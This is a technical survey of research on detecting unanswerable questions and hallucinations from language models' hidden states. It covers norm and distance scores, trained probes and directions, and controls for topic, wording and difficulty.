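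When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball", but it declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise. The questions differ only in the name, and both have correct answers. The model's internal features suggest why it treated them differently. One group of features, which promotes replies such as "I cannot find a record", is active by default whenever a user asks something. Other features respond to familiar people and topics and suppress the first group. These are strongly active for the question about Jordan, but they do not suppress the default for the one about Batkin.

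In the request about Karpathy, several of the familiarity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model decline. Activating them in the request about Batson made it invent a paper. Recognising the name was apparently enough to override the default, even though the model did not reliably know which papers Karpathy had written.

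This may explain some associated hallucinations, but it is a single case. The changes needed to alter the model's replies were also large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Other parts of the model must also affect whether it answers.

A distance score might well distinguish Karpathy from Batson, because Karpathy is more famous. The Karpathy request would then score as safer, even though it produced the false answer.

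### An organ that does not exist

A question about an invented entity can be entirely familiar in every other respect. The 100 questions about a fictional organ in *Jev in Medicine* are an extreme case, because they otherwise follow the format of a medical examination. Each offers four medical answers as well as "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer", and the last is always the correct choice. The study ran the test on 26 and 27 September 2026:

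| Model | Medical answer | "None of the above" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | 63 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | 40 | 56 | 4 |

GPT-6 Sol chose a medical answer on 23 more questions when it reasoned first. Chance would not easily explain that difference, but the study ran each version only once. The reasoning may have helped the model find the most plausible option when it should have questioned whether the organ existed.

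The official scoring is strict in counting "None of the above" as wrong, since someone who knew that the organ was fictional could reasonably choose it. If both options count as rejections, GPT-6 Sol rejected the medical answers on 37 of the 100 questions when it used reasoning and on 60 when it didn't. On questions that did have a correct medical answer, it rejected the medical answers only 2% of the time with reasoning and 3% without.

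The model therefore did not process the questions about the organ as ordinary medical questions. Its hidden states must have contained whatever led it to reject the options, even if the prompts were close together by ordinary measures. The cause could have been the unfamiliar organ or options that did not fit the question. The study examined only the model's behaviour, not its hidden states.

The same test included 62 malformed exam questions for which "I don't know" was also correct, some of which referred to media that were not supplied. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol chose a medical answer for 55 of these and "None of the above" for only 2. It was even less likely to reject the medical answers here than when the organ was invented. Questions like these can mention only real diseases and symptoms and be unanswerable just because a piece of information is missing.

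GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence would not have been a dependable warning either. With reasoning, it made 237 errors on the full test of 1,373 questions, and in 180 of them it gave its chosen option a probability of at least 90%. The fictional organ accounted for 91 of the errors. Even if all 57 of the less confident errors were about the organ, at least 34 errors about it would still have had a stated probability of 90% or more.

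## Can a trained direction or probe find what norm and distance miss?

Norm and distance use fixed rules to combine thousands of entries into one number. A trained direction combines the entries in a way learned from labelled examples. In open models, such directions separate answerable prompts from unanswerable ones well above chance. But most of the evidence comes from questions about a supplied passage or prompts that break a rule of mathematics or programming, and very little concerns facts that a model has to recall.

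### One useful entry among thousands

Suppose that hidden states have d entries, each varying at random with a standard deviation of 1. Every entry averages 0 for answerable prompts, and only the first entry's average changes for unanswerable prompts, to 2. A detector that uses only the first entry has an AUROC of Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92, for any d.

Distance from the answerable centroid adds up all the entries. The squared distance averages d for answerable prompts and d + 4 for unanswerable ones, with variances of 2d and 2d + 16, so

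$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{4d+16}}\right)$$

| Entries | Reading the first entry | Distance from the centroid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 4,096 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The centroid is at zero here, so the norm gives the same results as distance. Mahalanobis distance doesn't help either, because every entry varies by the same amount and there is nothing to correct.

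In practice, the useful direction has to be estimated from labelled prompts. The simplest way is to average the hidden states of each group and subtract one average from the other. With n prompts per group, chance differences in the other entries tilt the estimate, and its cosine with the true direction is about 2/√(4 + 2d/n). For 4,096 entries, the estimated direction has an AUROC of about 0.59 with 50 prompts per group, 0.75 with 600 and 0.90 with 10,000. Real hidden states probably need fewer prompts because their entries tend to vary together, but a direction estimated from a few dozen may still be mostly noise.

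### Early probes on questions with passages

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, asked whether models that answer unanswerable questions still represent that those questions are unanswerable. All of their questions came with a passage. For Natural Questions and MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, they made unanswerable cases by supplying wrong paragraphs, choosing those whose embeddings, from a separate encoder, were closest to the question's. This leaves little difference in embedding distance between answerable and unanswerable cases, although the right paragraph may often have been closer still.

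They trained a logistic-regression probe on 800 examples, using the last-layer hidden state at the first token of the reply. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. The second column follows from the share of unanswerable questions in each test set.

| Dataset | Flagging every question | The model's replies | Replies after a hint | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
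| SQuAD 2.0 | 67 | 37 | 92 | 90 |
| Natural Questions | 82 | 6 | 86 | 86 |
| MuSiQue | 57 | 8 | 75 | 78 |

The probe did far better than the model's ordinary replies, even though it used hidden states from the same prompts. But on Natural Questions it was only 4 points better than flagging every question. The hint, an instruction mentioning that a question might have no answer, worked about as well as the probe on all three datasets. The model could therefore use the information in its replies once the prompt gave it the option. The hints also lowered the models' scores on answerable questions by about 8 points on average.

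Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether a model uses the information the probe detects. In Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, they removed from the first token's hidden state everything that a linear probe could use to predict answerability. On SQuAD, the model's F1 for recognising unanswerable questions fell from 50 to 31. Exact answers to answerable questions also fell, but by less, from 87% to 82%.

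### A direction chosen by its effect on the reply

A probe may pick up a pattern that predicts the label but has no influence on the model. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tried to avoid this by choosing directions for their effects. They started with a difference of means for every layer ℓ and for each token position p between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply:

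$$v_{\ell,p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h^{(j)}_{\ell,p} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{(i)}_{\ell,p}$$

The first sum covers M unanswerable examples and the second covers N answerable ones. The prompts told the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage did not contain the answer. To compare the candidates, they added each one to the model's hidden states on a separate set of prompts and measured the probability p of the token "un", which begins that word. They kept the candidate with the highest average of

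$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This quantity is −4.6 when the probability is 1% and 0 when it is 50%. The selected directions came from layers near the middle of each model.

A new prompt's score is the dot product of its hidden state h with a unit vector in the chosen direction. This equals ‖h‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so the score depends on the norm as well as the angle. Doubling the length of h without changing its direction doubles the score.

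Lavi and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT on four datasets. Each dataset had 1,200 questions for training, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Three of the datasets were the ones Slobodkin and colleagues had used. The fourth, RepLiQA, has questions about documents that people wrote for it and that do not appear on the web. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. Random guessing would score about 50.

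| Dataset | Llama's replies | Llama, direction | Llama, classifier | Gemma's replies | Gemma, direction | Gemma, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.9 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 80.3 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| RepLiQA | 68.1 | 96.4 | 98.1 | 62.3 | 89.0 | 98.0 |
| Natural Questions | 75.1 | 78.6 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 80.6 | 83.2 |
| MuSiQue | 69.6 | 77.1 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 83.8 |

The classifier is a logistic regression like the one Slobodkin and colleagues used. It beat the direction every time, though often narrowly. The direction scored between 75.9 and 96.4 and beat the models' own replies in six of the eight comparisons. In the other two, both with Gemma, the replies did better, slightly in one and clearly in the other.

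The direction can't only be detecting that the model is about to write "unanswerable", even though these hidden states come just before the reply. It flagged 96% of the unanswerable RepLiQA questions, while Llama declined only 42% of them.

Adding more of the direction did not make the models better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. At the strongest setting, they declined 97% of unanswerable questions but also 95% of answerable ones. Subtracting the direction reduced these rates to 19% and 2%. The direction influences whether the models abstain, but adding a constant amount of it pushes them towards abstaining on every question.

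### A passage changes the task

The direction works best on RepLiQA, where its scores are high even though the models could not have learned the documents' contents in training. It must therefore reflect whether the passage supplies an answer, which a model can work out by comparing the passage with the question rather than by recalling facts.

Questions such as "Who founded this village?" come without a passage to compare them with. Slobodkin and colleagues left such questions to future work. A detector would have to determine whether the model has stored the fact, and trained probes have done poorly at a related task, distinguishing right from wrong answers about familiar people.

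Lavi and colleagues also tested their directions on two collections of questions without passages. On Yin and colleagues' collection of unanswerable questions, which includes philosophical questions and matters of opinion or scientific dispute, they obtained F1 scores of 71 to 79 after adjusting the cut-off. On CREPE, whose false presuppositions can look like ordinary facts, the scores were 59 to 62. Questions about philosophy or opinion differ from factual questions in subject and wording, so the higher scores are easier to explain without assuming that the directions detect what the model knows.

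### Transfer depends on the cut-off

A direction from one dataset often ranked the questions in another well but needed a new cut-off. Suppose answerable questions in the first dataset have an average score of 2 along the direction and unanswerable ones 4, so the best cut-off is 3. If the averages in a second dataset are 5 and 7, the direction separates the two groups just as well, but a cut-off of 3 flags almost every question as unanswerable.

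Something like this happened when Lavi and colleagues applied Llama's SQuAD direction to MuSiQue. It flagged 98% of the unanswerable questions, but its macro F1 was only 48.6, which means that it also flagged most of the answerable ones. A new cut-off, chosen with labelled MuSiQue questions, raised the score to 77.0 without any change to the direction. Averages over all twelve pairs of different datasets follow the same pattern:

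| Method | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 66 | 69 |
| Direction, original cut-off | 69 | 73 |
| Direction, new cut-off | 82 | 79 |

Lavi and colleagues conclude that the direction generalises better than the classifier. With the original cut-offs, its average advantage is only 3 to 4 points. Most of the remaining gain comes from new cut-offs, which were set for the direction but not for the classifier. The classifier's poor transfer might also be largely due to its cut-off. AUROC would have been a fairer comparison because it does not depend on a cut-off.

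Someone who deploys a detector on a new kind of question needs labelled examples of that kind to set a new cut-off. Without them, the detector may flag nearly everything or nearly nothing.

### Impossible mathematics and code

Du and Hu used prompts that had no passage and broke a formal rule. They tested eleven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on 800 matched pairs each in mathematics and Python code. They took the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, usually from a layer near the middle of the model.

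They first found the 100 directions in which the answerable training prompts varied most and removed those components from every hidden state. This gets rid of much of the variation in subject and phrasing that drowns a small difference. If R(x) is what remains for a prompt x, and μ_U and μ_A are the averages of R(x) for unanswerable and answerable training prompts, the recognition direction and the score are

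$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_U - \mu_A}{\|\mu_U - \mu_A\|}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \cos\big(R(x), \hat d\big)$$

On prompts not used to compute the direction, the AUROC averaged 0.94 and ranged from 0.84 to 0.99 across the 22 combinations of model and subject. The same method averaged 0.91 without removing the common variation, so the removal helped but was not essential. In three of four cases, a linear classifier did at least as well on the full hidden states as on the reduced ones, which also shows that the signal is not confined to what remains after the removal.

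The averages conceal large differences between types of prompt. These are AUROCs from an overlapping set of eight models:

| Impossible prompt | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of a divergent series | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The square root of a negative number, in the real numbers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Division by zero | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| The inverse sine or cosine of a number outside its range | 0.75 | 0.99 |
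| A trigonometric function where it is undefined | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| The inverse of a singular matrix | 0.55 | 0.96 |

The highest scores occur where a single symbol often shows whether the question is answerable, such as the zero in "84 ÷ 0" or the minus sign in the square root of −9. Du and Hu closely matched the lengths of the prompts, but that doesn't remove these cues.

A singular matrix has no such cue, because no single entry shows that it lacks an inverse. The matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2), for example, has no inverse because one row is twice the other. On singular-matrix prompts, Mistral-7B's direction scored 0.55, barely better than guessing, while the direction from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.96. The Qwen result is better evidence of recognition than the perfect scores on negative square roots.

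The signal also exists before instruction training. Du and Hu found an average AUROC of 0.98 on mathematics in six base models, trained only to continue text. This fits Du's earlier suggestion that the anomaly does not come from later training.

### Recognising without abstaining

Models that carry this signal still answer many impossible prompts. For example, a model may reply 0 when asked for cot(−540°), which is undefined. Du and Hu argue that the models detect that such prompts are impossible, but that this information does not reach whatever makes them abstain.

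Their main evidence comes from comparing the recognition direction with the direction that governs refusals of harmful requests. Following earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, they computed the refusal direction by subtracting the average hidden state for 50 harmless prompts from the average for 50 harmful ones. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.087, an angle of about 85 degrees, so moving a hidden state 10 units along one direction moves it less than 1 unit along the other.

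This figure depends on first removing the 100 most variable components. With the full vectors, the cosine averaged 0.24, and for Gemma-3-4B on code it was 0.78. Du and Hu attribute most of the overlap to features unrelated to impossibility, such as topic and format. They may well be right, but the model works with the full vectors, so the overlap could still affect its behaviour.

The refusal of harmful requests is also an odd standard for mathematics, where the right reply to a question about a logarithm to base 1 is that it is undefined, rather than that the model can't help. Du and Hu therefore computed another direction from the models' behaviour. They averaged the hidden states for impossible prompts that a model had correctly called invalid, then subtracted the average for those it had answered anyway. Across six combinations of model and subject, this direction had an average cosine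 of 0.40 with the recognition direction and only 0.08 with the refusal direction.

In the eight combinations where Du and Hu examined the replies, the models called the prompt invalid 184 times and answered it anyway 202 times. None of the replies contained a plain refusal such as "I cannot answer". Du and Hu take this as a sign that recognition rarely leads to refusal, but nearly half of the replies handled the prompt correctly by calling it invalid.

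An overall AUROC could be high only because the direction detects the prompts that the model already gets right. The figures rule that out for Mistral-7B, if the sample is typical. Its AUROC on mathematics was 0.91, and it called 29 of 50 impossible prompts invalid. Even if the direction ranked those 29 perfectly, its AUROC on the other 21 would have to be

$$\frac{0.91 - 0.58 \times 1}{0.42} = 0.79$$

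So some of the signal is present even when the model answers anyway. It could still be weaker on those prompts. If so, the model would need a stronger signal rather than a better connection between recognizing an unanswerable question and abstaining. Comparing the average score of the 29 prompts with that of the 21 would help tell these explanations apart, and the cosine of 0.40 suggests that the averages would differ.

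Du and Hu tested whether the recognition direction can affect replies by adding it to the hidden states of four of the models as they generated text. Adding it made Mistral-7B call answerable prompts invalid more often than adding a random direction did, by 33 percentage points in mathematics and 35 in code. Subtracting it on impossible prompts that the model had originally called invalid made the model give ordinary answers more often, by 38 and 44 points.

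The other three models were less consistent. Strong pushes often made their output repetitive or nonsensical, and Qwen3-14B never reached a 30-point effect in mathematics, whichever way it was pushed. A language model assigned most of the labels for these replies, and the researchers checked only some of them. The experiment shows that the direction can change some models' replies, but it is weaker evidence of how much the models use that direction without a push.

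In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence for models that reason step by step before answering. They found that these models can recognise the flaws in unanswerable questions but often fail to abstain. They raised the abstention rate by monitoring the models' recognition and intervening during reasoning, without reducing reasoning performance.

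### How much the labels matter

All of these directions were found using prompts labelled as answerable or unanswerable. Du and Hu tried four methods of finding their direction without labels, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.675. The recognition signal is therefore not among the most prominent patterns in the hidden states, even after the 100 largest components are removed. This fits the example of one useful entry among thousands and explains why an unsupervised distance can miss what a trained direction finds.

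Lavi and colleagues examined 100 of their direction's errors by hand and judged the dataset's label to be wrong in 26 of them. This suggests that the direction is somewhat more accurate than its scores indicate, although they did not check how often it matched a wrong label and was counted as correct.

Du and Hu mention a 2025 method by Kim and colleagues that detects likely hallucinations on ambiguous and unanswerable prompts by looking for missing information across the model's layers instead of a labelled direction. Like a trained direction, it uses more of the model's computation than the norm at one layer does.

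A more serious objection is that training finds whatever separates the labelled groups, which may be how unusual a prompt sounds instead of whether it has an answer. For example, training text probably contains "log base 2" far more often than "log base 1". Du and Hu tested several other explanations, including difficulty. Their direction separated hard answerable prompts from easy ones with an AUROC of only 0.61, compared with 0.96 for detecting impossibility. But they did not test how plausible or common the prompts were.

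A useful control would compare "84 ÷ 0" with "0 ÷ 84". Both are unusual and contain the same symbols, but only the second has an answer. The results on singular matrices are already some evidence against plausibility as the explanation, since a singular matrix need not look any stranger than an ordinary one. Plausibility also seems a weaker explanation for the questions with passages, because both the question and the passage are ordinary text. A direction trained on those questions might instead learn how closely the question and passage match in subject, though the deliberately similar wrong paragraphs make that harder.

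### From one kind of impossibility to another

If unanswerable questions shared one recognisable feature, a direction learned from one kind should work on the others. A direction learned from mathematics mostly works on code, and vice versa, with the average AUROC falling by only 0.08 from 0.94. The two kinds must therefore share a good deal, although Du and Hu count the drop as evidence against a general direction for unanswerable questions.

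Transfer to ordinary language is less reliable. In eight models from an earlier stage of the work, directions derived from mathematics had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.90 on FalseQA, the collection of questions with false premises. On school mathematics problems that lacked necessary information, the range was 0.64 to 0.98, but length alone could identify nearly all of the unanswerable problems in that collection. When Du and Hu matched the lengths, the average AUROC was still 0.80.

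Another way to find a direction is to train a sparse autoencoder, which learns features without labels, and then choose among those features. According to Lavi and colleagues, a 2025 study by Heindrich and colleagues found features that detected unanswerable questions well in the dataset used to choose them but transferred inconsistently to other datasets. Learning features without labels evidently doesn't solve the transfer problem if the researcher still needs one labelled dataset to choose among them.

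The effect on replies was weakest for factual questions. Du and Hu used pairs of SQuAD 2.0 questions about the same passage, which contains the answer to only one of them. Adding a recognition direction on the answerable questions made the models say that the passage lacked an answer only 4 to 24 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. They could not measure the reverse effect because, without intervention, each of the four models recognised that the answer was missing in at most four of the sampled questions.

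These factual questions still come with a passage. None of the directions has had a comparable test on questions about invented places or future events matched with similar factual questions, such as the currency of Atlantis with the currency of Japan. They have had no comparable test on meta questions either. That test would be especially demanding because the labels would have to come from each model's own answers to the direct questions.

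## How can a test tell knowledge from topic, wording and difficulty?

A detector can rank a model's right answers above its wrong ones without any information about what the model knows, because some kinds of question are easier than others. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions about geography and 100 about local history, and gets 90% of the geography questions right but only 20% of the history ones. Now take a score that is 1 for every geography question and 0 for every history question. It depends only on the topic, yet it ranks most pairs of a right and a wrong answer correctly:

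| Right answer about | Wrong answer about | Pairs | Ranked correctly (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | History | 90 × 80 = 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Geography | Geography | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 |
| History | History | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 800 |
| History | Geography | 20 × 10 = 200 | 0 |

Across both topics, the AUROC is 8,450/9,900, or about 0.85. Within either topic, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. Hidden-state norm would behave like this score if geography prompts had longer vectors than history prompts. Embedding distance would too if the reference set were mostly geography prompts.

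Scoring each topic separately removes this shortcut, but only for topics the researcher has labelled. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* describes several other shortcuts. In Mintaka, a collection of trivia questions, LLaMA-3-8B got 73% of yes/no questions right but only 40% of those with a numerical answer, so a detector could score better by recognising the form of a question. Faulty answer keys can also create shortcuts. ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts, accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If the key marks many good answers about people's fields as wrong, a detector that flags every such question will look accurate.

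### Predicting errors from the question alone

A more general control is to train a classifier on nothing but the question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* does this with sBERT, a separate encoder with 22.7 million parameters. The classifier uses sBERT's vector for each question to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct will answer correctly. Since sBERT is too small to store many facts, the classifier's AUROC estimates how much the question gives away. Subtracting it from the AUROC of a probe on LLaMA's own hidden states gives the paper's measure of what remains:

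| Questions | Text-only AUROC | Probe AUROC | Difference before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Explain (longer descriptions) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

In the rows marked "new topics", the training and test questions share no topics. The probe's AUROC on ParaRel falls from 0.89 to 0.70 in those rows, so much of its apparent success depended on topics that were in its training questions.

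The difference on ParaRel doubles, which the paper takes as a sign that probes use more of the model's own information once shortcuts are weaker. The Explain results point the other way, and the subtraction is misleading in any case because AUROCs don't add up. A gain is harder to achieve near 1 than near 0.5. If the text signal and the model's own signal were independent and followed bell curves, their AUROCs would combine as

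$$z_{\text{probe}}^2 = z_{\text{text}}^2 + z_{\text{model}}^2, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

On ParaRel, the model's own signal would then have an AUROC of 0.78 in the original test and 0.69 on new topics, even though the difference is larger on new topics. Both figures are approximate, because what a model knows is related to topic, so the two signals overlap, and because LLaMA's hidden states may describe the question in more detail than sBERT's vectors do.

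The paper does not apply the subtraction to a model's confidence, on the grounds that a single number can hold little information about the question. But the geography score is a single number and encodes the topic perfectly, so this argument does not justify exempting norm and distance. It is better to train the text-only classifier with and without the norm or distance and see whether adding it improves the predictions.

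### Correctness and refusal in small models

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared probes with four classifiers that had no access to hidden states. The first used the words of the question. The second used simple features such as the question's length and any year it mentioned, the third added the subject area, and the fourth added a label for expected difficulty.

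Kazei also wrote a new set of 784 questions to break a common link between dates and errors. If a test combines easy old facts with events after the model's training ended, a detector can predict errors by looking for recent years. Kazei therefore included 153 obscure older facts, two thirds of which Qwen3-1.7B got wrong. For that model, the best classifier of each kind made the correct prediction this often:

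| Prediction | Without hidden states | With hidden states | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer or not, all questions | 80.0% | 82.4% | 2.4 |
| Right answer or not, older facts | 81.8% | 84.8% | 3.0 |
| Right answer or not, obscure older facts | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or confabulation, all questions | 82.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 |
| Refusal or confabulation, recent events | 77.4% | 87.0% | 9.6 |

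Hidden states added at most 3 points for predicting correctness, which is within the variation between test splits. They added clearly more for telling refusals from confabulations (confident wrong answers), but that gain mainly reflects the reply the model is about to give. The model's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the ten tokens that the probe's direction favoured most were all versions of "as".

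The gain for correctness is not small in every model. On two larger trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, hidden states added 24.9 and 21.3 points for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's gain remained when Kazei removed its refusals (20.8 and 17.7 points). Model size does not explain the difference, since a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. The hidden states of some models therefore contain considerable information about correctness that these text classifiers miss.

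The norm seems to carry very little of it. Kazei recorded the norm of Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state at the last token, just before the final normalisation. It averaged 1,665 for right answers, 1,627 for wrong ones and 1,636 for refusals, with standard deviations of 312, 184 and 89. If the right and wrong groups follow bell curves with those spreads, the AUROC for separating them is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1665 - 1627}{\sqrt{312^2 + 184^2}}\right) = 0.54$$

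That result does not yet control for topic or difficulty. It comes from only one position in one small model, and a middle layer could do better.

### What hidden states add to the visible answer

A detector that runs after the model replies should also predict correctness better than one that reads only the reply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had Qwen3 models write conclusions from logical premises. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, so their errors were visible in the text. When predictions were made before the answer began, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe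 in transfer tests.

The results were very different when the models only had to say whether a given conclusion followed. The 0.6-billion-parameter model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, although the correct answer to half of them was "no", so its answers did not distinguish conclusions that followed from those that didn't. A probe on its hidden states scored 0.96, compared with 0.76 for word overlap between premises and conclusion and 0.64 for a separate encoder.

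Villuri and colleagues then removed the premises, which are needed to tell whether a conclusion follows. The probe still scored 0.82, so some false conclusions must have looked wrong on their own. For false conclusions that only swapped who did what, the AUROC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, so most of the signal in those cases depended on comparing the premises with the conclusion. Removing the premises is a useful control for any question that comes with a passage, but a question about a recalled fact has no premises to remove.

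Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add when a detector already has everything else. Their baseline combined the prompt, the answer's text and format, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. Each source had its own classifier, and a final classifier combined their scores. They then added one more score, from a classifier trained on hidden states. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did two cybersecurity tasks, recalling the catalogue codes of attack techniques and software weaknesses and answering multiple-choice questions:

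| Task and model | Baseline AUROC | With hidden states | Gain | Share of misranked pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Codes, Llama | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |

The last column is the gain divided by the baseline's distance from a perfect score. By that measure, hidden states helped about equally on both tasks, and the gains on codes are tiny mainly because the baseline had little room to improve. For Qwen, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.983 from the codes alone, because it could learn which ones exist.

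The gain also depends on how complete the baseline is. Llama's gain on multiple choice was 0.060 when the baseline's answer text included only the chosen option, and 0.039 when it also included Llama's full explanation. Li and colleagues took the hidden states from the answer itself, so these gains are weak evidence of how well a score computed from the prompt alone would work.

### Two answers to the same question

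A test can hold topic and difficulty constant by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes each token through its layers four times. Kirin sampled several answers to each of 1,164 logic questions and applied a probe to the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, leaving out answers that stated a conclusion within those tokens.

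Across questions, hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.153 over token probabilities alone. When Kirin added six facts about the question, such as the length of its proof, to the baseline, the gain fell to 0.053, with a margin of error that included zero. Difficulty could therefore explain much of the probe's apparent gain.

The probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. Both answers in each pair were to the same question, so difficulty can't explain the result. But a classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens was right for 75% of the pairs, so the signal was also in the visible text. Similar tests on school mathematics and on another version of the model gave 53% and 57%, neither clearly above chance.

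A norm or distance taken from the prompt can't pass this test, because both answers follow the same prompt and so get the same score. An equivalent test for such scores keeps the question fixed and changes what the model knows. One could train two copies of a model on invented facts, teaching set A to the first and set B to the second. A score that depends only on the text would rank the questions the same way in both copies. If its AUROC for separating known from unknown facts is 0.7 in the first copy, it is 0.3 in the second, and the average is exactly 0.5. Both copies would also need to learn other facts about every name, or the score could succeed by detecting which names are familiar.

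### Held-out templates and the best of many layers

A random split of the questions can put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. Kazei generated questions from templates such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?" and notes that the splits did not keep questions from the same source file together. A classifier can then learn how often the model correctly answers questions from that template. Villuri and colleagues avoided this by training on 29 of 30 logical structures and testing on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure.

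Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also inflates the AUROC. With 70 known and 70 unknown facts, the AUROC of an uninformative signal has a standard error of about 0.05, and the best of 29 independent uninformative signals would average about 0.60. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. There were 29 layers to choose from for Kazei's probes and only four versions of the text baselines, so a gain of a point or two may be due to selection alone.

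One solution is to fix the layer beforehand, as Li and colleagues did by always using the layer 70% of the way through the model. Another is to choose the layer using only the training questions. Villuri and colleagues did this and chose layer 18 with all 30 of their training sets, and the AUROC changed by no more than 0.001. A third is to repeat the whole search with shuffled labels, as in the Bielik study.

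The choice of which token's hidden state to test also needs care. *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of artifacts in tests of hallucination detectors, describes a case in which a hidden state labelled as coming before the answer already encoded the answer's text.

Most of these controls apply to norm and distance as well as to trained probes:

| Control | Norm | Distance | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
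| Text-only baseline, topics scored separately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correction for choosing the layer or token | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out templates and topics | Only for choosing settings | Also for the reference set | Yes |
| Two answers to one question | Only after the answer starts | Only after the answer starts | Only after the answer starts |
| Training on shuffled labels | No | No | Yes |

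A norm has no weights to train, so it can't memorise templates, but a researcher can still tune the layer, the cut-off and whether high or low values count as knowledge. For distance, the reference set serves as training data. If that set shares templates with the known questions but not the unknown ones, the known questions will be closer to it for that reason alone.

Training on shuffled labels shows how well a probe does when there is nothing to learn. Its score can still be above chance. In a separate experiment on ranking finished answers, Kirin's shuffled probes picked the best answer 33% to 42% of the time, compared with 28% by chance, and Kirin could not explain why.

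### Four versions of each question

Meta questions need a test that separates the effect of knowledge from the effect of wording. Each item could consist of two facts of the same kind, one that the model knows and one that it does not, each with a direct and a meta question:

| | Direct | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Known fact | Who founded village A? | Do you know who founded village A? |
| Unknown fact | Who founded village B? | Do you know who founded village B? |

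The researcher would ask the direct question several times in different words, each time in a new conversation. They would label the fact known if the answers are nearly always right, label it unknown if they are nearly always wrong, and drop it otherwise. The meta question gets the fact's label, whatever the model replies to it. The two villages should have names with the same number of tokens and pages with similar numbers of views, because name length or familiarity could otherwise separate them.

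Both scores would come from the last token of the prompt, at one layer chosen beforehand. All four prompts should end with the same few tokens. The norm has to be measured before any normalisation step.

The reference set for distance should contain only known facts, and none of the test items or their templates. Excluding the test items removes an advantage that Du's answerable prompts had, because they helped form the centroid they were measured against. Half of the reference questions should be meta questions, since a set of only direct questions could make every meta question look unfamiliar. Any average vector the method subtracts should also come from the reference set.

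The results should be separate for each wording. Suppose that the norms are:

| | Direct | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Known fact | 100 | 90 |
| Unknown fact | 95 | 85 |

Within each wording, the known fact always has the larger norm. If we mix the wordings, the known meta question (90) ranks below the unknown direct one (95), so only three of the four known-unknown pairs are in the right order. A cut-off of 92.5 would sort prompts by wording rather than knowledge, because it would accept both direct questions and reject both meta questions.

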